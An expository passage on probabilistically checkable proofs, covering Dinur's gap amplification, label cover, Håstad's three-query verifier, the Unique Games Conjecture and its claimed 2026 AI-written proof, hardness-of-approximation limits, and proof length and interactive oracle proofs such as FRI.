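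The number of rounds is about log₂ m, so the graph grows by a factor of at most C^(log₂ m), which equals m^(log₂ C). If C were 8 and m were a million, twenty rounds would multiply the size by about 10¹⁸, or m³. This increase is large but polynomial in m. A round that squared the number of constraints would make the graph far too large, because twenty such rounds would turn a million constraints into 10^6,291,456.

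### Checking many edges with few coins

A verifier that checks t random edges instead of one is about t times as likely to find a broken edge when broken edges are rare. But picking the edges independently takes t times as many random bits, which squares the number of constraints even for t = 2.

Dinur's verifier saves coin flips by taking a random walk. It starts at a random vertex and repeatedly follows a random edge. If every vertex has d edges, each step needs only log₂ d more flips, however large the graph is. With d = 8, a step takes three flips and multiplies the number of possible walks by eight.

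The edges of a walk lie close together, however, which makes the walk useless on some graphs. For example, a graph might have a million vertices arranged in separate rings, one of which is a triangle with the three equations from the earlier examples, which have no common solution. A walk that starts outside the triangle never reaches it. If all the other constraints can be satisfied together, then at most three walks in a million include a violated constraint, however long the walks are. The gap therefore never exceeds 0.0003%.

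Joining the rings with a few edges would help little, because walks would rarely cross between them. The graph has to be an expander. A graph's expansion is the smallest ratio of edges leaving a set to vertices in the set, taken over all nonempty sets of at most half the vertices. In a single ring of a million vertices, two edges leave an unbroken half of the ring, so the expansion is 2/500,000, or 0.000004. In a family of expanders, every vertex has the same number of edges d, and the expansion stays above a fixed positive number as the graphs grow. Most random graphs with a suitable constant d have this property, and there are also explicit constructions.

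On an expander, a walk soon loses its connection with where it has been. Let μ be the fraction of edges that are broken. Dinur uses a standard bound: if a walk has just crossed a broken edge, the probability that its k-th edge after that is also broken is at most

μ + (λ/d)^(k−1).

Here λ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix that records which vertices are joined. For the expanders in the proof, λ/d stays below a fixed number less than 1. Suppose λ/d is 1/2 and μ is one in a million. The bound is about 0.2% ten steps after a broken edge and about two in a million after 21 steps, which is close to the probability for a freshly chosen edge.

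A walk of 100 steps crosses 100μ = 1/10,000 broken edges on average. This average alone does not show that many walks find an error, because a few walks might cross many broken edges each. To rule this out, Dinur uses the inequality

Pr[N > 0] ≥ E[N]² / E[N²],

where N is the number of broken edges on the walk and E denotes an average. In the example, the bound on later crossings makes E[N²] at most about five times E[N]. At least about one walk in 50,000 therefore meets a broken edge, which is 20 times the chance for a single random edge.

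### Turning any constraint graph into an expander

The graph that comes from an arbitrary claim may not be an expander, and some of its vertices may have far more edges than others. Each round therefore begins by changing the graph in two ways.

Dinur first replaces every vertex with a "cloud" of copies, one for each of its edges, using a construction by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis. A vertex with 1,000 edges becomes 1,000 vertices, each of which keeps one of the original edges. New edges inside the cloud form an expander and require the copies they join to have equal colours. If they formed a ring, a prover could colour one half red and the other half blue and break only two of these constraints. In an expander with expansion h, the same colouring breaks at least 500h. The number of equality constraints a prover breaks is therefore at least proportional to the number of copies that disagree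 with the majority.

She then lays another expander over the whole graph and adds an edge from each vertex to itself. These added edges let a walk reach every part of the graph, and their constraints always hold, so they don't affect whether the graph is satisfiable. In the example with the rings, walks from anywhere could now enter the triangle.

Both changes reduce the gap, because they add constraints that a cheating prover can satisfy. If each vertex has four edges with real constraints and gains eight that always hold, the fraction of broken edges falls to a third of its previous value. The gap shrinks by a constant factor, and the next step more than makes up for this.

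### Powering

A constraint that checks a whole walk would involve every vertex on it, but an edge of a constraint graph can involve only two. The verifier could bundle several queries into one by asking the prover for several colours at once, but Radhakrishnan and Sudan give a small example where this fails. A verifier tosses a coin, and accepts on heads only if position 2 of the proof contains 1, and on tails only if it contains 0. It queries positions 1 and 2 on heads and positions 2 and 3 on tails, but ignores the answer from position 1 or 3. Any proof passes exactly half the time. If the verifier runs k copies of this test at once and bundles the queries, a prover can choose answers that pass with probability 1 − 1/2^k, so two copies raise the chance of acceptance from 1/2 to 3/4.

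The difficulty is that a bundled answer might not agree with any single proof. Ran Raz had shown that bundling reduces the error for a restricted kind of verifier, but his method makes the instance grow too fast for Dinur's purpose. Her solution, which she calls graph powering, bundles the colours of vertices near each other.

For each vertex v, the prover now writes a table with a colour for every vertex within t steps of v. Dinur calls this table v's "opinion" about its neighbours. The new graph has the same vertices, and its colours are these tables. Each walk in the old graph becomes an edge joining the walk's two ends. In Radhakrishnan's version, the walk stops with probability 1/t after each step, so its average length is t. To check a walk from a to b, the verifier reads the tables at a and b and checks each edge of the walk that both tables cover. It rejects if the tables disagree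 about a vertex on one of those edges, or if their colours break that edge's constraint.

If the original graph has a colouring that satisfies every edge, the prover can fill in all the tables from it, and every check succeeds. If no such colouring exists, the prover might write tables that contradict each other. To show that this doesn't help, the proof extracts one ordinary colouring from the tables. Each vertex u gets the colour that is listed for it most often in the tables where random walks from u stop. This colouring breaks at least a fraction unsat(G) of the original edges.

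Now consider a new constraint whose walk crosses a broken edge between u and v. The two parts of the walk on either side of this edge are independent, so the table at a says nothing about which table the verifier will find at b. There are two possibilities:

- Most tables near u and v give them their most common colours. The verifier then often finds the common colour for u at a and the common colour for v at b, and these two colours break the constraint.
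- The tables near u or near v vary a lot. The verifier then often finds that a and b disagree about that vertex.

Radhakrishnan and Sudan calculate that the verifier rejects with probability above 1/8 in either case. This and the bound for walks on expanders imply that powering multiplies the gap by at least a constant times t when the gap is below about 1/t.

In Dinur's version, every walk has exactly t steps and each table covers the vertices within t/2 steps. Her analysis counts only broken edges within about √t steps of the middle of the walk, because the tables at the two ends are easy to compare with the most common colours there. The guaranteed gain is therefore proportional to √t instead of t, and the constant depends on the size of the alphabet. Radhakrishnan's version removes that dependence. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026) uses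 this to adapt the proof to constraints on real numbers, where a variable can take infinitely many values.

Powering cannot increase the gap indefinitely. In June 2005, Andrej Bogdanov showed in a comment on Dinur's first version that for every t there are expanders with two colours whose gap is close to 1/2 and stays below 1/2 after powering. *Agreement theorems for high dimensional expanders in the small soundness regime* (2023) attributes this limit to the use of graphs, and concludes that no choice of starting graph can avoid it unless powering is changed. The PCP theorem needs only a constant gap, so the limit does not affect Dinur's proof.

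### Shrinking the alphabet

The tables make the alphabet much larger. With 16 colours, four edges at each vertex and t = 3, a table can have up to 125 entries of four bits each, so one new colour is a string of 500 bits and the alphabet has 2⁵⁰⁰ symbols. If the next round started from this alphabet, each table would contain 125 strings of 500 bits. After twenty rounds, one colour would have about 3.5 × 10⁴² bits. The verifier would still make only two queries, but each answer would be far longer than the original certificate.

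Writing each colour as a string of bits and splitting every constraint into small ones, as in the conversion to MAX-3SAT, shrinks the alphabet but can lose almost all of the gap. For an alphabet of 2^k colours, Radhakrishnan and Sudan find that this guarantees only a fraction 1/(3·2^(2k+2)) of the previous gap. With k = 500, the guaranteed gap is about 10³⁰² times smaller than the previous one, while powering increased the gap only by a factor proportional to t. The loss is so large because the bit strings for two colours may differ in a single position.

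Dinur instead writes each colour in an error-correcting code. Each constraint requires two blocks of bits to be the codewords of an acceptable pair of colours. She checks this by composition, attaching to each constraint a small PCP of proximity, which she calls an assignment tester. All the constraints on a vertex use the same block for it, so the prover cannot give the vertex different colours in different constraints.

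The code also limits how much of the gap this step loses. Suppose the code has relative distance ρ, and give each block the colour whose codeword is closest to it. If the colours of two blocks break a constraint, at least one of the blocks would have to change in a fraction ρ/2 of its positions to satisfy it. This is at least ρ/4 of the bits in the two blocks together, which is enough for the tester to reject with constant probability. The bound does not depend on the number of colours.

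Dinur can therefore work out the losses first and then choose t large enough to outweigh them, even though a larger t makes the alphabet larger. In the version Carlson presents, shrinking the alphabet divides the gap by at most 3, so the rest of the round has to multiply the gap by 6 to double it overall. A gap of one in a million becomes six in a million and then at least two in a million.

The assignment tester can be very inefficient, because each constraint has a constant size however large the graph is. Dinur uses the long code, which encodes a string of s bits by listing the value of every true-or-false function of those bits. A three-bit string becomes 2⁸ = 256 bits, and a ten-bit string becomes 2¹⁰²⁴ bits. Radhakrishnan and Sudan use the Hadamard code instead. In *Revisiting Alphabet Reduction in Dinur's PCP*, Guruswami, Opršal and Sandeep use the long code in a more direct reduction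 that needs no assignment tester.

The constant C in the main lemma is therefore enormous. With the constants in Radhakrishnan and Sudan's analysis, t must be at least 20,480 for powering to double the gap, even ignoring losses in the other steps. The powered graph then has more than 10^441,000 edges at each vertex. Over all the rounds, the size grows by a factor of at least m^1,400,000. This is still polynomial because the exponent does not depend on m, but such a proof would be too long to write down, even for a tiny claim.

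### Comparison with the algebraic proof

Radhakrishnan and Sudan describe the algebraic proof and Dinur's proof as opposites. The algebraic proof first obtains a large gap and then reduces how much the verifier reads. Dinur starts with a small alphabet and a tiny gap. Each round of her proof enlarges the gap and returns the alphabet to its original size.

| | Algebraic proof | Dinur's proof |
|---|---|---|
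| Gap at the start | constant | 1/m |
| Alphabet at the start | grows with n | constant |
| Quantity to improve | size of the alphabet | size of the gap |
| Number of compositions | constant | about log₂ m |
| Main way of spreading errors | low-degree polynomials | walks on expanders |

Polynomials make a constant gap easy to obtain. The hard parts are testing whether a table has low degree and arranging the proof so that it can be composed. Dinur's starting point needs almost no work, and she replaces low-degree tests, sum-check and curves with arguments about graphs. But she composes about log₂ m times, and each composition shrinks the gap, so powering has to make up for that loss in every round.

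The two methods can also be combined, because Dinur's rounds can start from any constraint graph with a small gap. If an algebraic construction provides a gap of 1/(log n)^c, about c·log₂ log₂ n doublings are enough, and Dinur used this to obtain much shorter proofs. She also extended the amplification to PCPs of proximity. In 2007, Oded Goldreich and Or Meir found that the proof of that extension lacked a step, and they supplied it.

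Dinur's proof still uses error-correcting codes, but on a much smaller scale. The algebraic proof encodes the whole assignment, so its codewords grow with n. Dinur encodes only single colours, using codewords whose length does not depend on n.

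## Which approximations the theorem rules out

The conversion from a verifier to MAX-3SAT leaves a wide range of ratios undecided. With ten queries, it rules out only guarantees above about 99.995% unless P = NP, while a random assignment satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average if each clause has three different variables. To find where in this range the limit lies, researchers built stronger verifiers. Most of these constructions start from a problem called label cover, widen its gap by parallel repetition, and encode the answers with the long code.

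### Label cover

A label cover instance is a constraint graph whose vertices are divided into a left and a right side, with every edge running between the sides. Each side has its own finite set of labels, and the value is again the largest fraction of edges that a labelling can satisfy. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) also describes the instance as a game between a verifier and two provers, Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate. The verifier picks a random edge, sends its left end to Alice and its right end to Bob, and accepts if the labels they return satisfy the edge's constraint.

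A 3SAT formula gives such a game. Alice receives a random clause, and Bob receives one of its three variables, also chosen at random. Alice must answer with values for all three variables that satisfy the clause, which leaves her seven possible answers. Bob answers with one bit, and the verifier accepts if it matches Alice's value for his variable. Bob's answers define an assignment for the whole formula. If this assignment violates Alice's clause, her answer must differ from it on at least one variable, so the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/3. If every assignment violates at least a fraction γ of the clauses, the value of the game is therefore at most 1 − γ/3.

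### Parallel repetition

To lower the value, the verifier can draw k edges at once, send Alice all k left ends and Bob all k right ends, and accept only if all k pairs of labels are acceptable. Each prover still gives a single answer, though a longer one. The value need not fall from v to v^k, as it would if the rounds were independent, because each prover sees all of its k questions before answering any of them.

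Uriel Feige found a game in which playing a second round in parallel doesn't reduce the provers' chance of winning. The verifier sends a random bit to each of two provers, Alice and Bob. Each must reply with a name and a bit, and they win if the replies are identical and the named prover really received that bit. The other prover can only guess it, so they win half the time. When they play two rounds in parallel, Alice uses her bit from round one in both replies, naming herself in round one and Bob in round two. Bob names the same people but uses his bit from round two in both replies. They win both rounds whenever these two bits are equal, which is still half the time.

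Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that if a game's value v is below 1, the value of k parallel rounds falls exponentially as k grows, though it may fall more slowly than v^k. Together with the PCP theorem, this implies that for every ε > 0 there is a fixed number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish label cover instances of value 1 from those of value at most ε. A formula with m clauses gives m^k questions for Alice, which is polynomial in m because k is constant. But the number of labels grows quickly with k. Ten rounds of the 3SAT game give Alice 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible answers.

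### The long code

A verifier that can read only three bits cannot read whole labels of this kind. The prover therefore writes each label in the long code, which Dinur also used for her assignment tester. If there are r labels, the codeword for label j lists the j-th bit of every r-bit string. With three labels, the strings run in order from 000 to 111, so the codeword for label 2 is 00110011.

A verifier can therefore answer any yes-or-no question about the label by reading one bit of the codeword. The codeword has 2^r bits, where r is the number of possible labels. For 282 million labels, 2^r has about 85 million digits, but it is still a constant because r does not depend on the length of the claim.

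Every long codeword is the Hadamard codeword of a message with exactly one 1. The linearity test therefore accepts long codewords, but it also accepts sums of several coordinates, which do not identify a single label.

### Håstad's three queries

Johan Håstad solved this problem in the late 1990s by adding noise. Bhangale and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Inapproximability of Generalized Linear Equations over a Finite Group*, describe the core of his verifier as a test of a single table f. For tables of bits, it works as follows:

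1. Pick two random strings x and y, and let z = x + y.
2. For each coordinate, with a small probability ε, replace the bits of x, y and z there with fresh random bits.
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(z).

A codeword of the long code depends on only one coordinate, so the noise seldom affects it. If ε is 1%, the codeword passes the test 99.5% of the time. A sum of 101 coordinates passes 68% of the time, and a sum of 1,001 passes barely more than half the time.

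The full verifier uses two tables, one for each end of a label cover edge. It reads one bit from Bob's table and two from Alice's. Instead of adding x to y, it adds a longer string that gives each of Alice's labels the bit x gives to the matching label of Bob's. The same equation then also tests whether the two labels satisfy the edge's constraint. A table of zeros would pass every time, so the proof stores a bit for only one string in each complementary pair, and the verifier flips that bit to get the other.

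Suppose the claim is false but some proof passes with probability ½ + δ, for a fixed δ > 0. Fourier analysis then shows that on a constant fraction of the edges, the two tables are correlated with related sums of a few coordinates. Choosing one coordinate at random from each sum gives a label for each vertex, and these labels satisfy a constant fraction of the label cover constraints. If the verifier starts from an instance with enough parallel rounds, no labelling can satisfy that large a fraction, so no such proof exists.

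Each of the verifier's checks is a linear equation in three bits. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish lists of such equations in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε from lists in which no assignment satisfies more than ½ + δ. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than half the optimum by any fixed margin, while a random assignment satisfies half of the equations on average. Because of the noise, the verifier lacks perfect completeness. This is unavoidable with linear checks unless P = NP, since Gaussian elimination finds an assignment satisfying all the equations in polynomial time whenever one exists.

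The limit for MAX-3SAT follows by replacing each equation with four clauses. For a + b + c = 0 these are

(not a or b or c), (a or not b or c), (a or b or not c), (not a or not b or not c).

All four clauses hold if the equation does, and exactly one fails if it doesn't. Breaking half of the equations therefore breaks one eighth of the clauses, so guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the optimum is NP-hard. Håstad proved that this remains true even for formulas that can be fully satisfied. A deterministic algorithm can also reach 7/8 by setting the variables one at a time, choosing each value to maximize the average number of clauses satisfied if the remaining variables were set at random. Bhangale and Zhang call constraints like these "approximation resistant", meaning that no efficient algorithm beats random guessing.

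### Limits for other problems

For many other problems, researchers start from label cover or Håstad's equations. In Max-Cut, the task is to divide a graph's points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In vertex cover, it is to choose as few points as possible so that every edge touches at least one of them. In set cover, it is to choose as few sets as possible from a given list so that together they contain all n elements.

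| Problem | Best guarantee of a known efficient algorithm | NP-hard to guarantee better than |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equations in three bits | 1/2 of the maximum | 1/2 |
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the maximum | 7/8 |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 of the maximum | 16/17, about 0.941 |
| Vertex cover | 2 times the minimum | √2, about 1.414 times |
| Set cover, n elements | about ln n times the minimum | (1 − ε) ln n times |
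| Clique, n points | a factor of about n(log log n)²/(log n)³ | a factor of n^(1−ε) |

The last two limits hold for every fixed ε > 0. For set cover, the best algorithm repeatedly takes the set that contains the most elements not yet covered. For a million elements, ln n is about 13.8. For clique, returning a single point already achieves a factor of n, and the limit rules out almost any improvement on that.

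For Max-Cut and vertex cover, the two columns differ. A simple algorithm finds a vertex cover at most twice the minimum size by repeatedly adding both ends of an edge that has neither end in the cover. The Max-Cut algorithm, by Michel Goemans and David Williamson, assigns each point a vector of length 1, with the vectors of joined points as far apart as possible overall, and separates them with a random plane through the origin. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the algorithm's ratio, from which the worst angle between the vectors of two joined points works out to about 133.6 degrees. An edge at that angle counts as 0.8445 of an edge in the vector problem, but the plane separates its ends with probability 133.6/180, or 0.742. Dividing 0.742 by 0.8445 gives the ratio of 0.878.

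### The Unique Games Conjecture

Max-Cut is a system of equations aᵢ + aⱼ = 1, one for each edge, so the value of either variable in an equation leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. In 2002, Subhash Khot considered unique games, whose constraints have the same property but allow any number of values, called labels.

If all the constraints can hold at once, a unique game is easy to solve. A label for one point determines the labels of all the points connected to it, so a computer can try each label for that point in turn. But if even 1% of the constraints must fail, this method soon reaches one of them and assigns wrong labels from there on. The Unique Games Conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games of value at least 1 − ε from those of value at most ε.

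The conjecture would close both gaps in the table. Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that it implies an exact limit of 0.878 for Max-Cut, and Khot and Oded Regev showed that it implies a limit of 2 for vertex cover. Prasad Raghavendra then proved that, under the conjecture, a general version of the vector method is optimal for every kind of constraint satisfaction problem. Bhangale and Zhang note that his theorem covers almost satisfiable instances and does not give the best ratio explicitly. They describe the question as wide open for instances that can be fully satisfied.

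O'Donnell once described researchers as about evenly divided on whether the conjecture was true. In 2018, a series of papers completed the proof of a weaker version, the 2-to-2 games theorem. In a 2-to-2 game, the labels at each end of an edge are grouped into pairs, and an edge's constraint is satisfied when its two labels belong to matching pairs, so each label has two acceptable partners. The theorem establishes that it is NP-hard to distinguish such games with value at least 1 − ε from those with value at most ε.

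This is fairly literally half of the conjecture, because each 2-to-2 constraint can be split into two unique ones. One matches the first label of each pair with the first label of its partner pair, and the second with the second. The other matches first with second and second with first. Labels that satisfy the old constraint satisfy exactly one of the new ones. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish unique games of value about one half from those of value close to zero, whereas Khot's conjecture is that it is hard to distinguish value close to 1 from value close to zero. The theorem also gave the √2 limit for vertex cover. Boaz Barak, who had been a vocal doubter, told Quanta Magazine (*First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture*, 2018) that this was "very strong evidence" for the full conjecture.

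### The claimed proof of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI published a claimed proof of the full conjecture, *The Unique Games Theorem*, dated 23 September and one of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys some of these manuscripts, relying largely on AI readings of them, and identifies one main new device in the proof. Labels are encoded through a nonlinear map from a larger space of strings, together with noise that rarely changes the label a string decodes to. Yet any linear test of high enough rank detects the noise at least an eighth of the time. Honest provers therefore almost always pass, and the central theorem behind the 2-to-2 result can still be used against dishonest ones. Dana Moshkovitz also regards a new error-correcting code as the crucial step.

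A correct proof must be compatible with an algorithm that Sanjeev Arora, Barak and David Steurer found in 2010. For unique games of value 1 − ε, it takes about 2^(n^c) steps, where c approaches zero as ε does. If a reduction turned 3SAT formulas of length n into games of length n² for every ε, the algorithm would solve 3SAT in about 2^(n^(2c)) steps, much faster than most researchers believe possible. In the claimed proof, the exponent of the game's length grows fast enough as ε shrinks to avoid this conflict.

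The proof comes with 475 Lean files. According to Xie, they state the conjecture in full and include a Dinur-style PCP theorem, Håstad's result on linear equations and the central theorem behind the 2-to-2 result, all proved from scratch, but Xie did not compile them. A successful compilation would show that the steps follow logically, provided the files add no unproven assumptions. Experts would still have to confirm that the definitions express Khot's conjecture.

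When Xie wrote in October, none of the manuscripts had been peer-reviewed, and OpenAI's catalogue listed their review status as "unchecked". Other researchers were also cautious. On 22 October, Buhai and colleagues discussed what follows "if this proof is correct", and Moshkovitz titled a 10 November video "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)". These reactions show that specialists take the proof seriously, but they do not confirm that it is correct.

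Buhai and colleagues found an algorithm for Max-Cut on graphs where each point has at most d edges, which improves on 0.878 by about 1/d. Raghavendra had conjectured that an improvement of about 1/√d was possible. For d = 10,000, that would be an improvement of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof that no efficient algorithm can improve on 0.878 by much more than 1/d assumes both the Unique Games Conjecture and that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomized algorithms. If OpenAI's proof is correct, only the second assumption is needed.

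### Four-to-one games and graph colouring

The Unique Games Conjecture would not settle problems that require perfect completeness, such as colouring a graph that is guaranteed to have a valid 3-colouring. Khot proposed a second family of conjectures for these problems. In a d-to-1 game, each of Bob's labels is compatible with exactly d of Alice's, and each of Alice's with exactly one of Bob's. Khot conjectured that for every d of at least 2, it is NP-hard to distinguish d-to-1 games with value 1 from those with value at most ε. In October 2026, Fei and colleagues proved this for d = 4.

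The 3SAT game above is close to 4-to-1, since each of Bob's bits is compatible with three or four of Alice's seven answers. But its value may be close to 1 even for a false claim, and parallel repetition, which lowers the value, also makes d larger. After ten rounds, one of Bob's answers can be compatible with as many as 4¹⁰ of Alice's, or more than a million. Fei and colleagues instead start from quadratic equations, which, unlike linear equations, are hard to solve even when all of them can hold at once. An extra layer of checking then converts them into linear equations that the methods behind the 2-to-2 theorem can handle.

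It follows that for every fixed k, finding a valid colouring with k colours is NP-hard even if the graph can be coloured with three. Before this, researchers had proved it only up to k = 5. The best known algorithm uses slightly fewer than n^0.2 colours for a graph with n points, or about 16 colours for a million points, ignoring constants.

### Gadgets found by AI systems

The four clauses that replace a linear equation form a gadget, a small fixed set of constraints that stands in for one constraint of another problem. The choice of gadget affects how much of the gap remains. The 16/17 limit for Max-Cut comes from gadgets that Luca Trevisan, Gregory Sorkin, Madhu Sudan and David Williamson found with linear programming. In the case that sets the limit, a satisfied equation contributes 8.5 edges to the cut on average, and an unsatisfied one contributes 7.5. The average per equation is therefore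 8 if half of the equations hold and 8.5 if all of them do, a ratio of 16/17.

In 2025, Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to search for gadgets for Max-k-Cut, which divides the points into k groups instead of two. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the most successful versions. For k = 4, they lowered the ratio known to be NP-hard to beat from 0.9883 to 0.987. Checking a candidate gadget can take exponential time, so they also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the checking program.

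AI played a larger part in the related paper *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* (2026). According to its disclosure, Anthropic's model Claude proposed the main ideas, including the gadget families, and wrote the search and verification programs and the text. The human author directed the work and takes responsibility for having verified it. Each gadget is finite, so other researchers can check it with their own programs.

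### What each limit assumes

All the limits in the table depend only on P ≠ NP, although some originally required stronger assumptions. Feige's 1990s proof of the ln n limit for set cover assumed that problems in NP cannot be solved in n^O(log log n) steps, and Dinur and Steurer weakened the assumption to P ≠ NP in 2014. Håstad's limit for clique assumed that NP has no efficient randomized algorithms of a certain kind, until David Zuckerman removed that assumption. The limits of 0.878 for Max-Cut and 2 for vertex cover also depend on the Unique Games Conjecture, unless its claimed proof is correct.

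Other results rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that 3SAT on n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0 (as stated in Dias and Lima, *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, 2026). This is much stronger than P ≠ NP, which could still hold even if 3SAT could be solved in 2^√n steps. One such result concerns the problem of choosing k points in a graph with as many edges among them as possible. In 2017, Pasin Manurangsi proved that, under ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it to within any constant factor.

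ETH also gives stronger lower bounds on running times. P ≠ NP implies only that an algorithm for MAX-3SAT that beats 7/8 must take more than polynomial time. In 2008, Moshkovitz and Raz constructed shorter proofs, which imply that under ETH such an algorithm must take 2^(n^(1−o(1))) steps on formulas of length n, which is nearly exponential.

If ETH is false, these two proofs no longer establish their conclusions, though the conclusions may still be true. OpenAI released a claimed refutation in October 2026, which was under independent review when Dias and Lima analysed it. The claimed algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. This is still far more than polynomial, so the algorithm would not affect any result that needs only P ≠ NP. The running-time bound for MAX-3SAT could still be recovered from an assumption weaker than ETH, that 3SAT takes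 2^(n^(1−o(1))) steps on formulas of length n. The claimed algorithm is consistent with this assumption because n log log n/√log n is n^(1−o(1)).

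## How long the proofs are and what they cost to make

The length of a proof affects hardness results because a longer proof gives a larger constraint problem. Length matters even more to someone who wants to use the theorem to check a long computation, because a prover has to produce the whole proof. Such a user has to consider four separate quantities: the length of the proof, the time the prover needs to compute it, the time the verifier needs to check it, and the number of queries.

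The PCP theorem makes the number of queries constant but guarantees only that the proof length and the verifier's time are polynomial. The prover needs at least enough time to write the proof, and sometimes far more. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2012) point out in *On the Concrete Efficiency of Probabilistically-Checkable Proofs* that designers can make trade-offs among these quantities, such as using a longer proof to allow a faster verifier.

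### From a large polynomial to nearly linear length

The 1992 theorem guarantees a proof of length n^c for some constant c. In the analysis of Dinur's proof above, c exceeds a million. Around 2005, Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan constructed proofs of quasilinear length, meaning n times a power of log n. The number of bits their verifier read also grew as a power of log n.

Dinur reduced the queries to a constant by applying her amplification to this kind of proof. This takes only about c·log₂ log₂ n doublings for some constant c. If each doubling multiplies the proof's length by C, together they multiply it by C^(c·log₂ log₂ n). This equals (log₂ n)^(c·log₂ C), another power of log n.

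With two queries, however, Dinur's verifier catches a false claim only with a small constant probability. Repeating the test takes more queries, and the label cover reductions in the previous section need exactly two. Parallel repetition, which runs the test k times at once, keeps the two queries but raises the proof length to the k-th power. In 2008, Moshkovitz and Raz achieved a small error with two queries and proofs of length n^(1+o(1)). The extra factor n^(o(1)) grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, but faster than any power of log n.

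Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, combine two queries and quasilinear length with an error below any constant chosen in advance. They embed the constraint graph in a high-dimensional expander, which extends the idea of an expander graph from edges to triangles and larger sets. Two vertices that shared a constraint may no longer be neighbours in the new graph, so information about their colours has to travel through it. They send this information using a method from distributed computing designed for networks in which some computers are faulty. The shorter proofs also strengthen the running-time bound for MAX-3SAT. If ETH holds, no algorithm can beat 7/8 by a fixed margin in 2^(n/(log n)^C) steps, where C depends on the margin.

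It is still an open question whether a PCP can have both linear length and a constant number of queries. *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (August 2026) gives quasilinear length as the state of the art for constant queries. *Concretely efficient Computational Integrity (CI) from PCPs* (Ben-Sasson, 2017) lists a linear-length construction as a milestone, but its verifier reads n^ε bits.

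A quasilinear bound on proof length can include a very large factor. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026) calculates the power of log n for one such construction, which also keeps the certificate secret, and the exponent is above 27. When n is one million, its natural logarithm is about 14, and the 27th power of that logarithm is about 6 × 10³⁰. Ignoring constants, a proof of length n² would be shorter than this bound for every n up to about 10⁵⁷. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual proofs may be shorter.

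### Why short proofs were still impractical

According to Quanta Magazine, a prover using the PCPs of the 1990s would have needed thousands of years and a hard drive the size of a planet for any practical computation. Ben-Sasson and colleagues asked how long a computation has to be before a PCP saves any work.

One measure of whether a PCP is worthwhile starts from a world in which the verifier trusts the prover, so the prover runs the computation and the verifier only reads the claim. Compared with this, a PCP multiplies each party's time by some factor. Without a PCP, a distrustful verifier has to run the computation itself, which multiplies its time by the ratio between running the computation and reading the claim. In the simplest version of the measure, a PCP is worthwhile if the product of its two factors is smaller than this ratio. For example, a PCP that makes the prover 10,000 times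 slower and the verifier 1,000 times slower is worthwhile only for computations that take over 10 million times as long as reading the claim. The concrete-efficiency threshold is the computation size beyond which a PCP is always worthwhile.

Many PCPs, including those designed for hardness results, never reach such a threshold because the verifier takes at least as long as the computation. Ben-Sasson and colleagues built the first PCP in which the prover's and verifier's running times are both within a factor of a power of log T of the best possible, where T is the number of steps in the computation. Its threshold is finite, but calculating it would have required a full implementation, so they calculated a threshold for its most computationally demanding component, a PCP of proximity for Reed–Solomon codes.

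A Reed–Solomon code treats a message of k field elements as the coefficients of a one-variable polynomial, and the codeword lists the polynomial's values at n points. For this component, the threshold is the smallest k at and above which the expansion in length times the number of queries is always less than k. The earlier analysis by Ben-Sasson and Sudan gave a threshold of 2⁶⁸³, or about 4 × 10²⁰⁵. A more general family of tests, with a sharper proof of how reliably they detect errors, reduced it to 2⁴³, or about 8.8 trillion. A message of that length would take up 70 terabytes at eight bytes per field element, although Ben-Sasson and colleagues called the threshold "tantalizingly close to practicality".

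### Proofs in several rounds

A fixed string, such as the written version of the sum-check protocol, has to contain answers for every random choice the verifier might make, although most of those choices never occur. An interactive oracle proof, or IOP, avoids this by restoring the interaction between prover and verifier. In each round, the verifier sends random values and the prover answers with a long string, of which the verifier reads only a few bits. The prover writes strings only for the values the verifier drew. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) notes that most practical proof systems start from an IOP.

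FRI, an IOP that Ben-Sasson and three co-authors published in 2018, tests whether a table is close to a Reed–Solomon codeword. As a small example, take the polynomial

f(x) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³

modulo 17, and list its values at the eight points 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 and 16. The prover separates the even and odd powers, so that f(x) = g(x²) + x·h(x²), with g(y) = 1 + 3y and h(y) = 2 + 4y. The verifier picks a random number ζ, say 5, and the prover sends a table of g + 5h, which is 11 + 6y. The eight points have only four different squares, so this table has four entries.

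To check the step, the verifier reads f at a point and its negative. From f(2) = 15 and f(−2) = 11, it computes g(4) = 13 and h(4) = 1. Position 4 of the new table should therefore contain 13 + 5 · 1 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17, and it does. The next round halves the table again and leaves a constant polynomial.

The three tables have 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 entries. In general, the total is less than twice the length of the first table. A written PCP for the same test would need a second table for each of the 17 possible values of ζ, and a third for each of the 289 pairs of values. Ben-Sasson's list also includes a two-round IOP of linear length with three queries, a combination of length and queries that nobody has achieved for PCPs.

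### Committing to a long string with a hash tree

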